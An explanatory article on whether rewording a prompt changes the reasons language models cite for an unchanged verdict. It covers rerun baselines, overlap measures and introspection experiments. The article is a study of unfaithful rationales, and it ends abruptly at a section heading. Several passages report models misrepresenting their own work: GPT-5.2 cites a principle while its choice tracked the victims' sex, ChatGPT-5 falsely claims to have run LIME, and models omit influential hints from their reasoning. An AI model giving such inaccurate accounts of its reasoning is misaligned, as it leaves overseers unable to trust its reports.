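# How prompt wording changes the reasons language models give for an unchanged decision

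## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sort cases into categories. They can label a loan application "approve" or "deny", or a social media post "hate speech" or "acceptable". The user supplies a prompt containing an instruction and the case, and the model returns a label as its verdict. On request, it also writes a rationale, which gives reasons for the verdict. People who oversee such systems may read the rationale as an account of how the model reached its verdict. That reading is harder to defend if rephrasing the instruction changes the reasons but not the verdict.

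Suppose a lender runs one loan application through a language model twice. The applicant has a low income, large debts relative to it, a few late payments, eight months in the current job and almost no savings. One instruction asks the model to "evaluate a person's profile", and the other asks it to "review the individual's profile". Both phrases come from *Accept or Deny?* (2025), a study of loan approval by language models that prints three wordings of the same prompt, but the applicant and the model's answers are fictional. The model answers "deny" both times. Its rationale cites income, debt ratio and late payments under the "evaluate" wording, but debt ratio, short employment and low savings under the "review" wording.

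A cited factor is a feature of the case that a rationale gives as a reason. The modest claim about examples like this one is that prompt wording influences which factors a model cites for an unchanged verdict. A much stronger claim, the surface account, is that the prompt's wording, rather than the process behind the verdict, determines the cited factors. A rationale is faithful if its cited factors are the ones that drove the verdict, so if the surface account is right, rationales are not faithful.

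The loan example fits the surface account, but it fits others too. Any of several sets of facts about the applicant would be enough for a refusal, so two different lists of reasons can both be true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines denials of this kind. Comparing the lists also cannot show which factors drove the verdict. Testing that requires changing the factors and checking whether the verdict changes. The comparison can establish only the modest claim, and even that takes some care.

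### Where the wording enters

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on everything it has written so far. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two basic orders in which a verdict and a rationale can appear. In the predict-then-explain order, the model draws a verdict y given the input x, and then a rationale z given both:

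y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)

The input x includes the instruction, so rewording the instruction changes x to x′. The verdict y may stay the same, but the rationale z now comes from p(z | x′, y) instead of p(z | x, y), and the two distributions need not be the same. Because the model writes the verdict first, the written rationale cannot have influenced it.

In the explain-then-predict order, the model writes the rationale z from the input x alone, then draws the verdict given both x and z. The rationale can therefore shape the verdict, but it doesn't have to, and two quite different rationales can still lead to "deny".

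An instruction about the rationale can also affect other parts of the response. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked models for a label, then for passages of the input that served as evidence, then for an explanation in English or Hindi. The choice of language applied only to the explanation, but it was in the prompt before the model wrote anything, so it could also affect which evidence the model chose.

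The order of answer and rationale can also change the verdict. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) swapped only the positions of the two, using two small models that take images and text. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave the same answer in both orders on 91.5% of the easier questions in a visual question-answering benchmark and on 82.2% of the harder ones. When the task was to recognise that a sentence contradicted a picture, the figure fell to 58.1%. A study that moves the rationale while rewording the instruction therefore changes two things at once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that even asking for reasons may influence the decision. A test of whether the decision stayed the same therefore needs to compare the verdicts given with the rationales, not verdicts from separate runs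 that asked only for a label.

A sound test of the modest claim needs a rewording that preserves the prompt's meaning and a verdict that stays the same. Researchers must code which factors each rationale cites; a measure of text similarity is not a substitute. They also need a rerun baseline, which is how much the rationales differ when the identical prompt is run again.

### A rewording that preserves meaning

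A rewording changes the instruction, the format or the text of the case and is meant to leave the task and the facts unchanged. Whether it does so is often debatable. One of the loan prompts describes the model as an expert in "financial analysis", while another adds knowledge of "credit assessment". The second phrase might reasonably suggest considering repayment history, even though most readers would call the task identical. If a model cites late payments under that wording, it is hard to tell whether it responded only to the choice of words or to a real difference in the task.

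Researchers can check whether differently worded prompts ask for the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade the output of other models. They had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each grading prompt. The versions scored 0.93 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning but only 0.38 on vocabulary overlap, which is roughly what a test of wording needs. Human annotators then rated how far pairs of prompts required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. That is fairly high but well short of identical, so a change in a model's reasons could be a sensible response to a change in the question.

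People's scores also vary when instructions are reworded. Ten annotators who graded answers using the same paraphrased prompts gave identical scores 78% of the time, though some of the differences came from disagreement between annotators rather than from the wording.

The effect of a rewording depends on how much of the text it changes as well as on whether it preserves the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) paraphrased patient descriptions to different degrees and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. Paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, and those that altered 60% flipped 14%. Two studies that both report "paraphrasing" may therefore have changed their texts by very different amounts. Yang, Levy and colleagues also acknowledge that no rewording of clinical text is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, since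 a small change can shift emphasis or make a patient sound less reliable.

### A verdict that stays the same

If rewording the prompt changes the decision, a change in reasons is expected, because a model that approves a loan will cite different things from one that denies it. So the test has to exclude these cases, and it matters how many there are.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, used a language model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. To check the labels, they had a second model reword the labelling instruction three times and applied each version to 1,000 tasks. The new labels agreed with the originals for 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks. The original labelling used a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is), and they report no rerun of the original prompt in this check, so some labels would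 presumably have changed even without rewording. The sample also took equal numbers of tasks from each of four exposure levels, so the rates may not hold for the natural mix of tasks.

Yang and colleagues found a comparable figure in medicine. When they paraphrased one sentence in each of 919 clinical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.1% of them and kept it on about 86%.

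Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, set a stricter standard. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original form and in five paraphrases, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to all six versions. On average, models did so on roughly 70 to 85% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The models always returned their most probable answer, so random sampling cannot explain why their answers changed on the other questions.

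The average obscures a difference between larger and smaller models. Among larger models, accuracy and consistency rose together (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller ones, accuracy tended to fall as consistency rose (−0.51). The weakest models tended to keep the same answer however the question was worded, and were often wrong. All 34 models date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend among the larger ones has continued, stronger current models should more often keep the same answer when questions of this type are reworded.

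Grading tasks are less stable. Subasic and colleagues measured agreement across five wordings with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged about 0.40 across models and tasks. It was 0.69 when the model judged whether an answer rested on the supplied evidence, and 0.28 when it marked open-ended replies from 1 to 10. Yes-or-no questions about the quality of a dialogue scored only 0.26 to 0.39, so limiting the model to a few possible verdicts does not by itself make them stable. A study of rationales on tasks like these would have to discard a large share of its cases because the verdict changed with the wording.

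Keeping only unchanged verdicts selects the clearer cases, so the remaining cases are not a random sample. In the automation study, most disagreements were between adjacent levels of exposure, as one would expect if verdicts change mainly in borderline cases. The selection is stronger when a study requires the same verdict across more wordings. Lunardi and colleagues found that the share of consistently answered questions fell with every paraphrase they added.

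It is unclear whether keeping only the cases where the decision stayed the same makes the reasons look more or less variable. A hopeless loan application may offer a dozen good reasons for refusal, so the rationales can vary widely. Another may be clear because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy last month, which every rationale will mention. A study can at least report how many cases it dropped and measure its rerun baseline on the ones it kept.

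A model's label can also stay the same while its probability of giving that label changes. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model whose probability of answering "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer is still "yes", but the reworded prompt has changed something in the process that produced it, and the rationale may reflect that change. This is one of several rival explanations for a change of reasons, and comparing labels alone cannot rule it out.

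### Counting factors

A test of the claim has to translate each rationale into a set of factors and then compare the sets. Computing how similar the texts are is easiest, but it is a poor way to compare rationales because wording and factors can vary separately. "Late payments" and "a record of missed instalments" name the same factor with no important words in common, while "the applicant's income is too low" and "the applicant's debt is too high" name different factors but share most of their words.

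Factor overlap does this. It is the number of factors that both rationales cite, divided by the number of different factors that they cite between them:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the loan example, the two rationales share one factor, the debt ratio, out of the five they name between them: income, debt ratio, late payments, short employment and low savings. Their overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, is 1/5 = 0.2.

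When two rationales list three factors each, the measure can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. Changing one factor in one list lowers it from 1 to 0.5, so only averages over many cases are informative. Those averages can be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If the loan file contained ten possible factors and each rationale listed three at random, the average overlap would be about 0.2, the same as in the example.

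The result depends heavily on how finely the coder divides the factors. If the coder treats income and savings as one factor, "financial resources", the two rationales share two factors out of four, and the overlap rises from 0.2 to 0.5 even though neither rationale has changed. Coders therefore need to settle the list of factors before they look at the results. Some studies let the model choose from a fixed list, partly because free-text factor names inflate apparent change, as *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) found.

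Overlap ignores order, so it misses changes in how a model ranks its reasons. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies models deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. It uses a rank correlation to compare how a model ranks the records' features under different prompting strategies. If a model cited the same three factors in a new order, the overlap would be perfect but the correlation would be lower.

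### Subtracting the rerun baseline

Two runs of the identical loan prompt may well produce different rationales, because the model samples its tokens at random. Any comparison between wordings also includes this variation. Excess change is what remains after subtracting the rerun baseline, the amount that rationales differ between runs of the same prompt.

Suppose that the average factor overlap is 0.6 between reruns of the same prompt and 0.4 between runs under different wordings. The difference between rationales is 1 minus the overlap, so it is 0.4 for reruns and 0.6 across wordings. The excess change is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Someone who looked only at the comparison across wordings would attribute the full 0.6 to the rewording, which is three times the excess change.

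The reruns should cover both wordings. If rationales vary more under the "review" prompt than under the "evaluate" prompt, a baseline from "evaluate" alone will be too small, and random variation will be mistaken for an effect of wording. The coding must also be the same throughout, so that a coder's inconsistencies affect both the baseline and the difference between wordings from which it is subtracted.

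The result of a wording test can depend on temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. Subasic and colleagues ran their grading prompts with temperature set near zero. Across five identical runs, 89.8% of scores were the same, with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa across different wordings was much lower, at 0.40. But when they repeated the identical runs at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting in everyday use, kappa was only 0.39. Rerunning a prompt at that setting changed the scores about as much as rewording it had at the lower one. A study that samples at ordinary temperatures and reports no reruns could therefore find large differences between wordings that are due only to random sampling.

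Reruns can show that wording matters, but not which feature of the new wording is responsible. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of changing a patient's gender or the style of a medical description in 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the answers changed more than repeated sampling would explain. Only 2 of those 14 still stood out when compared with a neutral paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text. This second comparison is also needed to support a claim such as that the word "risk" in an instruction makes a model cite late payments in its rationale.

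A study of shopping questions includes both main parts of the test, rewordings and reruns. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic to recommend products and varied the wording, for example by changing "best CRM" (software for managing customer relationships) to "top CRM". They made about 6,000 runs with paraphrased questions and another 6,000 with the same question repeated unchanged. Two other models extracted the recommended brands, and a brand counted only if both found it.

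Reruns of the same question gave brand lists with an average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its settings. Cosmetic rewordings, such as changing "best" to "top", lowered the overlap to 0.288 (95% confidence interval 0.215 to 0.361). Rewording therefore accounts for 0.21 to 0.32 of the roughly 0.71 difference between lists, which is less than half but still substantial. Sending the same question to the other company's model gave an overlap of 0.33, so rewording the question changed the list about as much as switching models did.

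The overlap was even lower, at 0.135, when the new question added a constraint, such as a country or company size. This result is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording, because a buyer who asks about a small start-up is asking a different question and should get different brands.

Even the cosmetic result should be discounted somewhat. The researchers reran a separate set of 50 questions, not the 20 or so they paraphrased, so some of the gap between the two overlaps may reflect the choice of questions. The models could also search the web, and a reworded question can bring back different pages and so give the model different information, whereas the loan applicant's file stays the same in every run. The researchers work for a company, Unusual, and their paper argues against commercial tools that track how often AI assistants mention a brand.

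More importantly, the study measured recommendations, not reasons. A list of brands is the model's answer, like "deny" in the earlier example, whereas the debt ratio is a reason. The experiment shows how rerunning the same prompt as a control separates the effect of wording from noise, but it doesn't show whether the reasons for a fixed answer would change in the same way.

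## Why reasons can change when the verdict does not

The different reasons in the loan example have at least four possible explanations besides the surface account, which attributes them to the wording alone. The applicant may have several failings, each enough for a refusal, and the model may mention different ones each time. The new wording may have changed how the model weighs the application without changing the outcome. The difference may be sampling noise, which would also appear if the lender ran the same prompt twice. Or the coder may have made a measurement error by counting "late payments" and "missed instalments" as two factors.

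These explanations make different predictions about excess change and about measured influence, which is how much a factor affects the verdict when researchers alter or isolate it.

| Explanation | Is there excess change? | Does measured influence change with the wording? | What happens to the cited factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface account | Yes | It need not | They follow the wording, whether or not they influenced the verdict |
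| Several adequate grounds | Possibly | No | They vary, but each is a real ground for the verdict |
| Changed decision process | Yes | Yes | They change in step with measured influence |
| Sampling noise | No | No | They vary just as much when the prompt stays the same |
| Measurement error | Possibly | No | They stop varying once the coder merges synonyms |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The wording might determine which factor the model mentions, but only among those that counted against the applicant. The surface account would then explain the choice of factor but miss that the decision process limited the options. The clearest evidence for the surface account would be a case where a model, under one wording, cites a factor that had no influence on the verdict.

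### When two different lists can both be right

A lender might refuse anyone with an income below £25,000, debt payments above 40% of income, or a missed payment in the past year. If an applicant fails on all three counts, a model can apply the rule in the same way under two prompt wordings but cite the income in one rationale and the debt in the other. Both rationales are true, since either failing is enough for a refusal.

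Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give exact definitions for cases like this, where every input and output is a yes or a no. A sufficient reason is a set of features, none of them superfluous, that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. The complete reason is all the sufficient reasons joined by "or". A feature is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason.

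Let I stand for low income, D for high debt and L for a missed payment. With ∨ meaning "or", the lender's rule is

deny = I ∨ D ∨ L

For this applicant, I, D and L are each a sufficient reason, and the complete reason is I ∨ D ∨ L. No feature is necessary, so a pay rise alone would not get the applicant the loan. Changing one factor at a time would not change the verdict, which is why some tests also keep one factor and mask the others.

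Darwiche and Hirth also describe a classifier that admits students who have passed an entrance exam and have also applied before, earned high grades or gained work experience. One applicant, Greg, has passed the exam, applied before and worked, but has poor grades. There are two sufficient reasons to admit him, the exam with the earlier application and the exam with the work experience. Accurate rationales for his admission could therefore differ, but any that gave a full sufficient reason would mention the exam and not his grades. A language model does not apply such a simple rule, but its rationales are worth checking for the same pattern, in which some factors always appear, others appear only sometimes, and irrelevant ones never do.

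Two different lists are harder to reconcile if each claims to give the most important factors. Suppose the lender uses points instead, with 5 for high debt, 4 for low income and 3 for a missed payment, and refuses anyone with 3 or more. Each failing is still enough for a refusal, but debt now counts the most. A rationale can then correctly give income as one reason, but not as the main reason. If each factor has the same influence under both wordings, two rationales that name different main reasons cannot both be right. Under the original rule, no failing outranks the others, so both rationales would be wrong to single one out.

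A model's output rarely specifies whether the reasons listed are all the grounds for the decision, some of them or the main ones. Under US lending rules, lenders must disclose the "principal reasons" for a denial, according to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. The CFPB requires no particular number but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender's model gives different principal reasons for the same application with no change in how it decides, at least one list is wrong. The applicant above has only three failings, so the lender could avoid the problem by listing them all.

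Researchers disagree about how much a faithful rationale has to include. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, to identify every causally important factor. By that standard, a rationale that mentions only the applicant's income is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, would call it incomplete, because any short text has to leave out much of what goes on inside a model.

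One experiment shows how a real influence can appear in some rationales and not in others. Researchers added hints to reasoning questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and sampled 128 responses to each question. They kept only the responses that gave the hinted answer, so the verdict was always the same, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the professor was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, but below 0.5 for two small Llama models.

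The 0.9 is consistent with most individual rationales omitting the hint. If the rate were the same for every question, a hint that appeared in only 13% of responses would appear at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in black squares that marked an answer. Chance and brevity may explain why responses omitted the professor, but they do not explain why the models so rarely mentioned the other hints.

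### When the decision process changes too

The argument from several adequate grounds assumes that the model weighs the application the same way each time, but it may not. One of the loan prompts mentions "credit assessment", which might lead the model to give missed payments more weight, even though it rejects the applicant with either prompt. Two different rationales could then each accurately describe the run that produced them, even if both claim to name the main reason.

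Many tests of faithfulness assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. *From Plausible to Actionable* traces this assumption to Jacovi and Goldberg, who described it in 2020. If it were true, an unchanged verdict would be good evidence of unchanged reasoning. The paper rejects the assumption for language models because removing a comma can change their output. It recommends measuring sensitivity to the prompt separately from random variation between runs. The assumption can fail even for simple classifiers. Darwiche and Hirth give an example in which flipping two features at once leaves the decision the same but replaces its only sufficient reason with a different one.

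Researchers have to measure each factor's influence under each wording to detect whether the decision process changed. Suppose they measure it only under the "evaluate" prompt and find that missed payments hardly matter. If the "review" prompt then produces a rationale about missed payments, they cannot tell whether the rationale is wrong or the model gave those payments more weight under that prompt.

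### Noise and miscounting

The rerun baseline accounts for sampling noise but can miss measurement error. Suppose the model cites only missed payments in every run, but calls them "late payments" under the "evaluate" prompt and "repayment history" under the "review" prompt. A coder who treats these as separate factors will find identical lists when rerunning either prompt and completely different lists when comparing the two. The excess change will be 1, the highest possible value, even though the factor is the same. This could happen whenever a model borrows words from its instructions, so synonyms still need to be merged when a rerun baseline is used.

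### How a small shift can change the reason but not the verdict

Reasons can also change more easily than verdicts because the model's choice between reasons is closer to even than its choice between verdicts. The effect of this smaller margin is easiest to see in log odds. If an option has probability p, its log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 for an even chance and rise as p increases.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of writing "deny", then a 52% chance of naming income first and a 48% chance of naming debt first. The log odds are 2.94 for "deny" and 0.08 for income. If a rewording lowers both by 0.5, the log odds of "deny" fall to 2.44 (92%) and those of income fall to −0.42 (about 40%). A model that always chooses its most probable option will still answer "deny", but it will now name debt first. The rest of the rationale may also change, because everything the model writes next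 depends on what it has already written.

A real rewording need not shift both by the same amount. The argument requires only a confident verdict and a close contest between factors.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive an approximate limit on how far a rewording can shift the probability of the next token. They treat the model as a smooth function of its hidden states, the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings, Δh the difference between them, and π(y | h) the probability of token y. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the function with a straight-line approximation, gives

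Δ log π(y | h) ≈ ∇ₕ log π(y | h₀) · Δh

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, then gives

|Δ log π(y | h)| ≤ ‖∇ₕ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

The first term on the right is how steeply the token's log probability changes with the hidden states, and the second is the distance between the hidden states that the two wordings produce.

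The bound is tighter for confident choices. With only two options, the gradient of log p is the gradient of the log odds multiplied by 1 − p, which in the loan example is 0.05 for "deny" and 0.48 for income. The same shift in log odds lowers the log probability of "deny" by 0.03 and that of income by 0.27, more than eight times as much.

Liu and Chu tested the bound on small models of at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in early layers to about 70 in later ones, and the bound grew with it. When they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording. But a large bound doesn't mean that the probability actually changes much. The straight-line approximation also works best when the hidden states are close together, and at a distance of 70 they probably aren't. As Liu and Chu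 acknowledge, they consider only a single next token, whereas a rationale contains many.

They also found that, in most of the models, the prompt template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, than the question did. But a template that raised every token's score equally would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so this result does not show that templates matter more than questions for what a model writes, and does not by itself support the surface account.

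When a model gives a reason, it is unclear how close in probability the factors it could name usually are. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that models write most tokens in a chain of thought with little uncertainty, and that a minority are "forking tokens", where the text could go in several directions. Names of factors may be among them, but *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that forking tokens are overwhelmingly connectives such as "wait" and "thus".

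The size of the effect also depends on how the model chooses its tokens. Let p and q be the chances that it names income first under the two wordings. If it samples at random, runs under different wordings name different first factors with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). For reruns of the same prompt, the average is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other gives the excess change:

excess change = (p − q)²

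With p = 0.52 and q = 0.40, the excess change is only 0.014. The first factor differs in about 50% of comparisons across wordings and 49% of reruns, a gap that only a very large study could detect. If the model always chooses its most probable option, the first factor never differs between reruns and always differs across wordings, so the excess change is 1. The measured effect of the same small shift therefore depends on the temperature setting.

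The arithmetic is the same whether or not the rationales are faithful. Both rationales are true if income and debt were each adequate grounds, but the one citing income is false if income played no part. So the fact that reasons change more often than verdicts does not by itself support the surface account. If the margin argument is right, reasons should stay the same across wordings when one factor dominates.

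### Whether models can report how they decided

The surface account would be far more plausible if models had no access to the process behind their verdicts. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that they have no such access. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts text token by token, as it does for any other text. If that run has no information about how the model made the earlier prediction, such as which activations produced it, the explanation cannot reflect that process. Sarkar thinks that asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt makes no difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* makes a weaker version of the argument, concluding that genuine introspection is unlikely.

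The argument holds only if the information is unavailable. But the same network produces both the verdict and the explanation, and when it writes them in one response, it can still use the internal states it formed while reading the case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the opposing view, called the privileged access hypothesis, that a model's internal states naturally store information about its own computation. Researchers have tested this hypothesis in several ways.

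In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models how much weight each attribute carried in a choice, which is close to asking for cited factors. They further trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary agents, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each agent weighed five attributes according to random numbers that never appeared in the training data. The researchers inferred the models' actual weights from new choices, then asked for the weights in separate conversations. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. Training the models to report the weights of some agents raised the correlations for the others to 0.74 and 0.75.

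This is good evidence that models can have some knowledge of what drives their choices, although a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variance unexplained. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring a decision as it happens. A model with only stored knowledge could correctly report how it usually weighs different factors but miss a change caused by rewording the prompt.

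A model can also make good decisions but report on them inaccurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen3-32B. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

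Even an accurate report may not depend on what it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report the activity of single neurons. The reports closely matched the natural values but often did not change to match when the researchers substituted different values, so the models must have been relying on correlated cues. Training on substituted values largely fixed this. A rationale could have the same flaw. Low income usually counts against a loan applicant, so a model that cites low income as a reason will often be right, even if the citation has no connection to how the model decided the case.

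Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models. They gave 18 models cases from health, business and ethics. Other models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer. Seeing the explanations removed a net 11 to 37% of the prediction errors. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the share of errors removed fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3.

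Models' own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations in all five families, which suggests some self-knowledge. But other models' explanations still provided 88 to 95% of the benefit, so most of it came from reasons another model could supply. Those reasons may still be true, since different models may decide such cases in similar ways.

Some explanations were plainly misleading. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it made the car swerve, again sparing the women.

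*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found no advantage from self-knowledge. It asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.24. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, it was 0.28. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage, perhaps because explaining a verdict just given is a different task from forecasting how often something will happen.

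*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes the result closest to the surface account. Song and colleagues asked a model to report its own temperature setting. Its answers followed the style of the text it had written rather than the actual setting, and another model that saw the same prompt and text could judge the temperature just as well.

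## Experiments that reword the instruction or change the format

No published study seems to reword an instruction neutrally and then compare the factors the model cites in cases where the verdict stayed the same. The closest studies change more than the wording, such as by telling the model to answer as a particular kind of person or by supplying the same facts in another file format. Most of them also either don't measure how much the reasons vary when the same prompt is rerun, or mix cases where the verdict changed with cases where it did not.

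### Stable reruns can hide an effect of wording

In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics that compared gene activity in two kinds of tissue from lung cancer patients. The models had to pick the 20 of 127 borderline genes whose activity was most likely to differ between the tissues. Riasat wrote two versions of the instruction, ran each ten times at a temperature of 0, and measured the overlap between the lists.

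Reruns of the same instruction gave very stable lists of 20 genes. Between the two instructions, Claude's lists shared all 20 genes (an overlap of 1.00), GPT-5.2's shared 17 (0.74) and Gemini's shared only 3 (0.08).

Rerunning a prompt shows only how much the output varies for that prompt, so someone who had only rerun one of Gemini's prompts would have thought its choice settled. At a temperature of 0 that variation nearly disappears, but any difference between wordings remains, as in the earlier example of a model that always names its most probable factor first.

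The gene lists are poor evidence about neutral rewording, though, because the two instructions set different criteria. One is to use both effect size (how much a gene's activity differs) and statistical evidence. The other is to rank mainly by effect size and use statistical evidence only to break ties. Riasat describes the prompts as semantically equivalent but acknowledges that the change in criteria may partly explain the results.

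A model that followed both instructions could well return different lists. When Riasat used a nearly identical balanced instruction elsewhere in the study, Gemini picked exactly the 20 genes with the strongest statistical evidence. Its very different list under the effect-size instruction may therefore just show that it followed the instruction. Claude picked none of those 20 genes under the same balanced instruction, so its perfect consistency between the two versions is hardly reassuring.

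A list of genes is also an answer rather than a set of reasons, like the list of recommended brands in the shopping study. The models did give reasons, in the form of a one-sentence "rule" describing how they had chosen, which each prompt requested, but Riasat left the rules out of the analysis. The rules might not have been much use anyway, because each prompt told the model how to prioritise, and a rule that matched the prompt could just repeat the instruction.

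### Ranked reasons under three kinds of prompt

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* compares reasons directly. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B pairs of records from ten datasets, such as two shops' listings for a camera. They asked the models to say yes or no to whether the records matched, and to score how much each field, such as the camera's model name or sensor, contributed to the answer. One prompt made only this request, another told the model to reason step by step, and another added ten worked examples with explanations.

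To compare two rankings of the same fields, the researchers used Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of fields and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Here C is the number of pairs in the same order and D is the number of pairs in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0. Five fields make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.6 would mean two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two.

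The agreement between ChatGPT-5's rankings under different prompts averaged about 0.6. Claude and Llama often scored between 0 and 0.5, so their rankings of the same fields differed considerably between prompts. The fields were fixed in advance, so these differences cannot come from models using different names for the same field. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for ranked reasons and found that fixing the names can make a large difference. In one task, a fixed list cut the share of ranks that changed between reruns from 0.93 to 0.24.

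Even with fixed names, rankings can vary between reruns, and the entity-resolution study does not report by how much. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and repeated every experiment five times, and the results varied by less than 5%. But that figure is for averages over whole datasets, which can stay the same while the rankings for individual records change. The tau scores also cover all pairs of records, including any for which a new prompt changed the verdict.

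The prompts also differ in much more than wording. Telling a model to reason first may change how it decides, and worked examples show it what kind of explanation the user wants. A low tau between these prompts could just as easily reflect a changed decision process as a superficial response to wording.

Unlike most studies of this kind, this one also checked whether the rankings were faithful, meaning whether the top-ranked fields drove the verdicts. The researchers removed the highest-scoring fields in steps, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and measured the area under the curve of the model's accuracy. If a ranking is faithful, accuracy should drop sharply early on and the area should be small. The area was between 0.15 and 0.32 for the models' own rankings, and below 0.1 for separate algorithms that find influential fields by altering the records and querying the model again.

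Asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding examples made the field rankings of ChatGPT-5 and Llama significantly more faithful. The rankings Claude gave as its reasons agreed little from one prompt to another, but only 2 of 12 comparisons between prompts showed a significant difference in how faithful they were to its verdicts.

That result could arise if each pair of records offered several adequate reasons for the decision and different prompts brought out different ones. It could also arise if Claude's rankings were only loosely connected to its decisions under every prompt. The algorithms' better scores suggest that the connection was at least looser than it could have been.

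The models were also unreliable at identifying what would change their verdicts. When the researchers asked them to edit one or two fields to reverse a verdict, the edits worked 63 to 81% of the time.

Asking for scores for individual words instead of whole fields had a larger effect. When the researchers averaged the word scores within each field, the resulting ranking of fields was often almost unrelated to the ranking from the scores the model had given the fields directly. Averaging may partly explain this, since a long field contains many unimportant words that lower its score. The best of the separate algorithms reached an average tau of only 0.15 to 0.35 on the same comparison, depending on the model.

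Finally, the researchers asked each model how it had computed its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, an established algorithm that alters an input many times and fits a simple model to the results, and it supplied the formulas. It had not run LIME, and in several replies it said that its numbers were placeholders or came from a rule of thumb. Claude described the same rule of thumb for all 20 records, while Llama named different methods for different records.

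The question asked for precise, formula-level terms, which may have encouraged ChatGPT-5 to produce formulas. With 20 replies per model and no other wording for comparison, this only suggests how a question can shape a model's answer about its own workings. The evidence also concerns how the models explained their verdicts, not how they reached them.

### Answering as someone else

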